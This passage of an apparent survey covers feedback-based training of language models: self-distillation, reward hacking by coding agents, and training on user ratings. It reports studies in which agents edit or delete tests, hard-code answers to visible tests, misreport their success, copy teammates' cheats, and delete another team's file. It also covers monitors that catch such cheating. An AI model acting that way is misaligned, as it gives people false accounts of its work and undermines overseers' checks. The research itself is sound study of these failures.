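| Mediocre | 0.5 | 75% | 1% | 63.7% | 67.6% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 39% | 28.0% | 21.9% |
| Average reward | | 0.425 | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.443 |

The SDPO-type step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher/student)^0.1 and rescales them to add up to 1. The student gives the mediocre answer 75 times the teacher's probability, so the step mainly makes that answer less likely. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, which was already four times as likely as the excellent one.

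If the teacher stayed fixed, more steps of this kind would eventually bring the student to the teacher's 0.605. The proof therefore shows that steady improvement isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that training ends badly. The result still matters for SDPO because the teacher changes along with the student, so a temporary decline in the student can affect later targets.

Agrawal and colleagues also object that SDPO judges each token only by the disagreement at that position. Suppose a program starts with a plan to which the teacher assigns a reasonable probability, but the plan leads to code to which the teacher assigns a very low probability. SDPO corrects the code but doesn't penalise the plan that led to it. In a two-step example, they show that this can leave a model with an average reward of 1/3, whereas accounting for later effects would raise it to 2/5.

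Their method, DistIL, changes both parts of the update. Its loss at each position is the cross-entropy

H = −Σᵥ π_T(v) log π(v),

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. This makes each token more likely in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. Under idealised conditions, a small update moves the student directly towards the teacher, as in the last column of the table. DistIL also penalises each token by the average loss at later positions, so choices that lead to more disagreement become less likely.

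On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2% of problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. On science questions, DistIL averaged about 3 points more than SDPO with each of two models, though SDPO did better on materials science with one of them.

The difference from GRPO was clearest on 738 mathematics problems chosen because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed all 512 attempts at each. With no successes to learn from, GRPO left the model unchanged. With reference solutions as feedback, DistIL raised the model's average score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 50.3% to 55.3%, while the score with SDPO was 49.6%. AIME has only 30 questions, and these scores come from the best checkpoint within 100 steps, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat.

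The evidence for penalising early choices is more mixed than the evidence for using a different loss. Hübotter and colleagues included the later effects of those choices in SDPO and found no measurable gain. When Agrawal and colleagues removed these effects from DistIL, it did worse on materials science and its scores varied more. The two teams used different losses, so both results could be right.

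### Text hints in Composer 2.5

Cursor used a more selective version of self-distillation to train Composer 2.5, the successor to the coding agent described in the previous section. A run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad action barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets the message "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls.

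Cursor inserts a short hint into the prompt just before the mistake, in this case a reminder that lists the available tools. The hint makes the invalid call less likely and valid calls more likely. Training then moves the model towards these predictions for that turn only, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole run. Cursor used such hints for many kinds of behaviour, including coding style and how the agent communicates.

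The hint contains more information than the error message, since "Tool not found" doesn't list the available tools. The hint resembles the lists of valid commands that helped Ray and Goyal's models in text adventures. It's unclear how much the hints helped, because Cursor doesn't report results without them and also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

### When to expect failure

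If feedback doesn't change the model's predictions, every advantage in SDPO is zero and the model learns nothing. A bare "time limit exceeded" may have almost no effect on the predictions of a model that can't identify which part of its program is slow. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes having the model write a diagnosis of each failure before the rescoring, but a wrong diagnosis would make the teacher worse.

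Wrong feedback is more dangerous than vague feedback. The faulty test from earlier expects the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be 3. A teacher that treats the test as correct will make the correct averaging code less likely, and the better it is at following feedback, the more harm it will do. GRPO would also penalize the correct program, but it wouldn't specifically train the model to return 3.

Self-distillation can also discourage useful reasoning. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's answers were about a third as long as GRPO's, with less repetition and fewer uses of "wait" and "hmm". They considered this an advantage, but they had turned off Qwen3's long reasoning mode. With that mode on, *STEPS* (2026) tested more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a variant in mathematics, and found that answers became shorter and less accurate. *Rebellious Student* (2026) attributes SDPO's instability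 in mathematics to the loss of words like "wait", which often come before a model corrects itself. In its own test on a Qwen3 base model, the score fell to zero within 20 training steps, although the answers became much longer.

A teacher that has seen one correct solution may also discourage other correct ones. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows this in a simulation with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earn the same reward. Self-distillation settled on whichever group already had a slightly higher probability under the model. GRPO kept both groups, as long as it included a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

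Training on a better-performing teacher's predictions may not improve the student. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent using its own successful runs as feedback (*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*). The model often did better with a successful run in its prompt, but training on the predictions it made that way produced no lasting improvement. The agent fell into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. Part of the problem was that the teacher changed with every update. Hübotter and colleagues had found a similar problem on LiveCodeBench, where SDPO peaked at 36.1% when the teacher always used the student's latest weights and at 49.3% when it used a slowly changing average of them. A slowly changing teacher also helped the search agent, although the agent's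 performance sometimes fell before it improved.

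## What happens when passing the tests is not the same as doing the task?

The two median tests from earlier expect 2 for the list [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. An agent can pass both without writing a good median function. It can fit its code to the visible tests by recognising these two lists and returning the expected answers. It can interfere with the tests, for example by changing the expected 2.5 to the 3 that its faulty program returns. It can also neglect a quality that no test measures, such as speed. For example, a function that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one is fast with four numbers but would effectively never finish with thirty.

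All of these are reward hacking because they raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The term suggests a deliberate trick, but an agent may also fail at the task because it couldn't do any better, and the test results can look the same in both cases.

### Software that works one feature at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads a common data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked separately whether a query could join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test could combine all three in one query. The specification required the features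 to work together, so the hidden tests added no new requirements.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on hidden tests could be much lower, especially on long tasks. The 90th-percentile gap between the two rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

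One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Its code for grouping rows worked alone, but couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. In a more blatant case, OpenAI's Codex agent was assigned to write a C compiler and submitted a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

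Such exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from features that didn't work together and from missed edge cases, which are mistakes that an honest programmer of limited ability would also make. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. The mixed effect of adding visible tests that combined features fits it too. These tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", which exaggerates the role of cheating, but it is still a good measure of how far a visible score overstates the quality of the software.

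The gap was also wide when coding agents built other agents. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) set 25 such tasks in *AgentSWE*. Ten asked for a new agent, ten for new features in an existing one, and five for a higher benchmark score. For the first two groups, the coding agent got a written requirement and two example cases, and could submit drafts to see how they scored on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six unseen cases, which also covered parts of the requirement missing from the examples. A language model graded the results.

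Eleven of the 50 attempts to create a new agent ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of these agents had its two example cases written into its code. But many of the new agents didn't work. Of 270 runs on unseen cases, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

The five benchmark tasks are better evidence of fitting to the visible cases, because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the unseen ones. Some of this difference is luck, since the version with the best visible score tends to be a lucky one. But Wang and colleagues inspected the code and found it tailored to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that sorted tasks by keyword and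 followed a prepared plan for each category found in the visible cases. The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

The examples still helped. On two of the creation tasks, the coding agent's average score on unseen cases was 34.3 and 29.3 points higher with two examples than with none. Four examples did no better than two on one task and worse on the other. Each condition had only three runs, so these averages are rough.

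### A library that the tests never reached

Hidden tests can't expose a failure in something they don't check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a data table written for React, a toolkit for building web pages, and asked for an equivalent in Angular, a rival toolkit. The new version had to be a library that other programmers could build into their own applications. The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. They had the original program to copy, so it was clear how the table should behave.

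The researchers had 222 tests of that behaviour. A library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a small demo application. In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Six of these 12 runs included a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library or its own code for four features of each table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard.

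| Access to the tests | Opus 4.7: tests passed | Opus 4.7: runs that bypassed the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with the warning | 222 | 0 of 3 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, without the warning | 222 | 2 of 3 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

The run that scored 161 never used the tests. In seven of the 11 runs that did, at least one of the four parts worked only because the demo had its own code for it. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in two versions with perfect scores. In the GPT-5.5 version, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In the Opus version, 12 of them failed, as they should. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet the agent's final message listed reusable components.

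The tests were correct, and a good library would have passed all of them, but passing them didn't show that a library existed. Without access to the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. Opus did best with both the tests and the warning, producing a working library with a perfect score in all three runs. Even then it skipped things that the tests didn't check. In each of the three runs without access, it wrote 10 or 11 unit-test files and included the file needed to publish the library, but it did neither in the six runs with access.

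The experiment used two agents and one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is. The comparison with the first row is also a little unfair, because the researchers wrote the demos in that row instead of the agents, and each demo naturally used the library it was written for.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured deliberate rule-breaking by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In the median example, this could mean changing the expected result from 2.5 to 3, or keeping the correct test and adding a second one that expects 3 for the same list. The agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the rules.

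GPT-5 passed 76% of altered SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the tested inputs or interfered with the comparison between the actual and expected output. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Stronger models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

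These rates come from tasks with no legitimate way to succeed, and an agent that can solve its task has less reason to cheat. But OpenAI's audit found real benchmark tests that a correct repair could fail, and an agent that meets one faces the same choice between cheating and failing.

The best figures for current models are in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

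Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are imprecise. The one for Opus 5.5 ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models means little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

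Severe cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the conversion was complete. Misreporting may be more common on harder work. In 6 of AgentSWE's 42 final reports on newly created agents, the coding agent claimed successes that its own records contradicted.

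### More rounds without more training

None of these experiments trained the models on the tasks, so a refinement loop can produce reward hacking without changing a model's weights, though the models may have learned it in earlier training. A failed attempt gives the model both a reason and an opportunity to look for a shortcut. If the loop also keeps the version with the highest visible score, as it did with the C compiler, a single successful shortcut can replace all the legitimate work.

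Zhong and colleagues compared a single submission with several submissions, after each of which the agent learned which tests had failed. On the original SWE-bench tasks, extra submissions raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83%. On the contradictory versions, they raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden scores didn't close as the agents did more rounds, and for Codex and Claude Code it clearly grew in later rounds. The gap can widen without the software getting worse, because the visible score may improve while the hidden score stays the same. But the result rules out the idea that agents replace early quick fixes with proper solutions if they have enough time.

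Cheating can also spread from one agent to another through shared text. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents were told that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with no earlier work to look at, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

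The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents were given a different problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. This looks much like anchoring, except that the example came from a teammate. If an agent's own rejected shortcut has the same effect, which Vaid's experiments don't directly test, a refinement loop should remove it from the prompt instead of leaving it there with an error message.

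### Readable, fast and secure code

A program can legitimately pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in *SusVibes*, a benchmark built from real software projects. Kadam also reviewed 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted, so a method that made code safer but harder to read would usually have counted simply as a success.

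Code also tends to get worse as agents keep working on it. In *SlopCodeBench*, which Kadam describes, agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure deteriorated. Instructing the agents to write good code improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline.

One response is to measure code quality as well and have the model fix the likely problems reported by a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Kadam tested such a loop along with nine other techniques. The loop did well at reducing the number of reported problems, but a language model acting as judge rated the code lower for every model tested. On HumanEval+, the loop also cut the pass rate by up to 9.94 points compared with a single attempt, even though it checked each program on the visible tests. This loss may be specific to HumanEval+, which the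 models had probably seen in training. No technique measurably changed correctness on newer contest problems.

The analyser's score was being hacked too, but Kadam found that the analyser worked better for choosing among several independent programs. With the same number of model calls, choosing this way did at least as well as asking for good code, planning first, self-refinement or adding a reviewer in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons, all on measures not used to make the choice. This method can also be hacked, and with two of the models, choosing from more programs lowered the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests.

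### When training rewards a hack

In a refinement loop, a model can hack the tests for the task at hand, but training on test results can make it hack tests habitually. The earlier GRPO calculation shows how. Suppose a task has a faulty test that no correct program can pass, and the model makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, and one passes by cheating. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38, so the update makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

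Choosing tasks by difficulty can make this problem worse. Developers often drop a group of attempts at a task if all of them fail. If the task can't be solved honestly, the only groups left are those in which some attempt cheated.

There is some evidence that training has this effect. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite an experiment in which just 1% cheating in the fine-tuning examples led to severe hacking once reinforcement learning began.

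The greater worry is that a model trained this way will also misbehave where there are no tests to pass. *The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) describes research at Anthropic in which reward hacking led to sabotage and deceit. Anthropic published more research on this in August 2026, which, according to Faisal, found that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. These findings suggest that faulty training tests can do more harm than distorting scores, though they don't mean that every model that exploits a test will become dangerous.

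### Which remedies work?

Several of these studies also tried to reduce the problem. The first four results in the table are from Zhong and colleagues, and the last is from Zhao and colleagues.

| Remedy | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests from the agent | Cheating on altered SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero | Agents solved fewer of the original tasks |
| Let the agent read the tests but not change them | Prevented edits to the tests, and so worked well for Claude Opus 4.1 | Agents could still write special cases |
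| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests | It fell only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench tasks |
| Let the agent stop and ask for human help | Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3 | The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Add visible tests that combine features | The gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points | The gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points |

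The result for hidden tests is less impressive than it looks. An agent that can't see a wrong expected value will hardly ever match it, so hiding the tests makes these tasks almost impossible to pass. It also removes the feedback that makes a refinement loop useful. If only some tests are hidden, the agent still gets feedback from the rest, but the hidden tests can only reveal the problem. If a developer sends the hidden test results back to the agent to fix, those tests become visible too.

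Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating included searching the internet for the published answer. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, tougher prompts made four models cheat more, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

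In *Building to the Test*, Opus never bypassed the library when warned that the tests weren't the goal, so the warning may have helped it. The warning did little for GPT-5.5. The instructions with and without the warning also differed in other ways, and three runs of each are too few to rule out chance.

Asking agents to test their own work more thoroughly has had little measurable effect so far. Wang and colleagues told coding agents to write extra test cases and run the finished agent end to end. The average score on unseen cases rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on another, but both increases were within the normal variation between runs.

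A second model can also check the record of a run for cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the code is more complex. Some failures need a different kind of check. Ma and colleagues found the unused libraries by inspecting the source code to see whether the demo called them, but they had to know to look for that problem.

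## How do user ratings become a training signal?

A user can notice faults in an agent's work that no test covers. For example, a programmer who asked for a reusable library will discover that the code isn't reusable as soon as she tries to build it into her own application. It is difficult to turn such discoveries into a training signal.

A thumbs-up gives one bit of information about one answer and doesn't show what the user liked about it. GRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, which is easy when software can test them all, but a chatbot user normally sees only one answer to a question. Ratings are also rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart, or "love" reaction, to about 0.1% of its messages. Users who rate answers may also want different things from those who don't.

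Earlier methods trained on comparisons by paid raters, who chose the better of two answers to the same prompt. One of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It needs both answers, so it can't use a thumbs-up on a single answer.

### Training on unpaired ratings

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the rival answer with a reference point. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO first measures how much training has changed the answer's probability:

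r = log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where π is the current model and π₀ the original. It then compares r with the reference point z₀, which measures how far training has moved the model's answers in general. The value of a rated answer is

λ₊ σ(β(r − z₀)) after a thumbs-up, and λ₋ σ(β(z₀ − r)) after a thumbs-down,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss is the answer's weight, λ₊ or λ₋, minus its value, averaged over all rated answers. The constant β controls how quickly the value levels off, and 0.1 works well in most cases.

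Suppose both weights are 1 and β is 0.1. Before training, r and z₀ are both 0, so every answer has a loss of 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. Later in training, z₀ is 2. An answer with a thumbs-up has r = 5, which for an answer of 200 tokens means each token has become about 2.5% more likely on average. Its loss is 1 − σ(0.3), or about 0.43. An answer with a thumbs-down has r = −3 and a loss of 1 − σ(0.5), or about 0.38. If training had also raised the disliked answer to r = 5, its loss would be about 0.57, above the initial 0.5.

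The reference point, z₀, discourages changes that shift the model's answers in general instead of favoring the liked one. If answers in general have drifted as far as the liked one, z₀ is also 5 and the liked answer's loss returns to 0.5. KTO estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, because generating new answers would be slow. Without the reference point, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4 points lower on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark.

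The weights λ₊ and λ₋ correct for unequal numbers of liked and disliked answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the liked answers 1 to 1.5 times that of the disliked ones. For example, if there are 1,000 thumbs-ups and 4,000 thumbs-downs and λ₋ is 1, λ₊ should be between 4 and 6.

One test of whether KTO depends on paired answers kept only one answer per prompt from a public set of rated conversations, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so this shows only that KTO did about as well with much less data. On GSM8K, a different model scored 50.0% when trained with KTO on one answer per prompt and 40.0% when trained with DPO.

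The researchers created these ratings from datasets of comparisons by labelling each winner as liked and each loser as disliked, then discarding the pairing. Ratings from people clicking buttons in a real product are probably noisier.

KTO has some protection against noisy ratings. An answer has the most influence on training when r is close to z₀. With β at 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 below z₀ has less than 3% of that influence. If someone accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a terrible answer, the model may already assign it such a low probability that the click has little effect. For the same reason, a thumbs-up on a good but unusual answer can also have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better when clean, consistent comparisons are available, and prefer KTO when the feedback is naturally yes-or-no.

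*MR-Align* (2025) builds on the method to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

### Meta's "love" reactions

KTO trains only on answers that people have rated. A reward model learns from those ratings to predict how users would react to other answers, so a developer can use it to score as many new answers as training requires.

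Han and colleagues built one from love reactions. They chose this signal over thumbs-ups partly because it was a better predictor of whether new users would stay. When the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups the figure was 5%. (These are correlations, so people who already liked the chatbot may simply have clicked more hearts.)

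The training data consisted of a million chatbot messages, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Messages that had received a heart were labelled 1 and the rest 0, so a good answer that nobody reacted to counted as a 0. The researchers raised the proportion of messages with hearts to 10%, about 100 times their natural share. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the label.

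The reward model scored a message with a love reaction above one without about 85% of the time. It was also good at comparing whole chatbots, since its average score for ten earlier versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with their rate of love reactions in live tests. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized proper refusals because users seldom give them love reactions.

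The researchers therefore combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, both trained on experts' comparisons. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring answer, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three chatbots then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

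| | No weight on love | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many came from the same users.

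Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness from 1.53 to 1.28 as 16%, but a percentage change means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. The drop is better read as the helpfulness model giving the original chatbot's answer a roughly 56% chance of being preferred.

The main change was a more cheerful tone, and love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also learned to end conversations. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. With the highest weight on love, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight, but that version still used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. Both versions asked about half as many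 follow-up questions as the original.

One proposal is to reward a predicted "love" reaction only when the answer also scores well on helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. A more cautious approach is to keep predicted reactions out of reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a system for training engaging chatbots, uses them only to help rank candidate answers, partly to avoid the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

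### Suggestions that programmers accept or reject

A code editor gets far more feedback than a chatbot because a programmer shows whether she likes a suggestion by accepting it or typing something else. Cursor's editing model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues use these reactions as rewards, without a reward model.

With example rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. To move this threshold to c, a developer can set the rewards to 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection. Raising c from 0.25 to 0.5 would make the editor show fewer suggestions, because one acceptance would then make up for only one rejection instead of three.

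The usual alternative to training Tab on user reactions is a separate filter that hides bad suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, which found that Copilot hid suggestions with a score below 15%. A small statistical model computed the score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Training Tab on the reactions can improve its suggestions as well as hide bad ones, while a filter can only hide them.

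The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted nearly the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

It's unclear how much of this improvement required training on users' reactions. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports a similar result for a model trained with another language model as the judge. Its November 2025 version made 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. GitHub used programmers' reactions to decide which version to release, after nearly 30 candidates had failed to beat the existing one. The two products had different starting points, so the figures don't show which method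 is better.

### Why the feedback has to be fresh

The policy gradient update behind Tab needs user reactions to the current model's suggestions. Suppose the old model often proposes the variable name `data2`, which programmers usually reject, and an update makes it propose `total` instead. The old records contain many rejections of `data2`, which the model now hardly ever suggests, and almost no reactions to `total`. Training on those records again could push the model further in a direction that no longer helps.

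There is some direct evidence that frequent updates help. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and is trained with users' clicks as part of the reward. In a ten-day live test, updating the model every day consistently raised the share of suggestions that users clicked. But shoppers' interests change daily, so the gain may have come from newer information about shoppers as well as from reactions to the current model's suggestions.

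A developer can reduce the need for new reactions from users by training on what users did themselves. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot model that predicts where in a file a programmer will want to make the next change. Its reward depends on how close the prediction is to where the programmer's cursor actually went, with a penalty for unnecessary jumps. The developer can use one recorded editing session to score any number of new predictions, including those of later versions of the model. But a useful jump counts as a mistake if the programmer hadn't thought of it.

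An earlier version, trained only to imitate recorded cursor movements, jumped too often because its training examples included too few cases where the cursor stayed put. Training with more of those cases produced a version that increased the amount of code programmers wrote through Copilot's edit suggestions by 23% in a live test, but programmers rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Duvvur and colleagues report that adding the reward increased the amount of code further and reduced rejections, but they don't say by how much.

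Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, train Tencent's code completion model on the code that programmers eventually leave in the file:

1. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the code on either side of the cursor.
2. The programmer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion and keeps working in the gap.
3. When she moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the software takes whatever is now in the gap as the right answer.
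4. A second language model shortens this answer to the length of a useful suggestion, and automatic checks remove faulty or unsafe code.
5. Training teaches the completion model to produce the shortened answer from the original surroundings.

This gives the model a full correction, whereas a rejection would show only that something was wrong. Over five months, the share of the model's suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the acceptance rate didn't improve just because the model made fewer suggestions. The team kept changing how it prepared the data, so it's unclear from the monthly figures how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from better filtering.

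Dong and colleagues found that their model became overcautious, the opposite of Copilot's problem, when too many of the training examples called for no suggestion. With 50,000 examples, the best mix was one empty answer for every ten that contained code. They also warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround, which the model will learn to imitate.

Such data also represents only the people a company can collect it from. In April 2026, GitHub began training on the suggestions that Copilot users accept or modify, and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out. The policy covers individual plans but not business customers, whose code may be quite different. Tencent's results suggest that the benefits of training on feedback can extend to other users. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6%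 with the one trained on feedback.

Users' written replies can provide corrections too. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a chatbot gives a longer answer than requested and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method trains the model on this complaint the way SDPO uses an error message. In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues train one model on user replies and program output in the same loop.

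### An agent updated every five hours

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on live feedback. Jackson and colleagues explain that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately but can't simulate the programmer as well. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of coding tests and releases it if the results haven't declined significantly.

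The cycle can take as little as five hours, so nearly all the feedback is about the current version. The rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a lot of data.

In a live test of Composer 1.5, a measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without the underlying rates or margins of error. Users may have been happier because the agent was faster, even if its code was no better.

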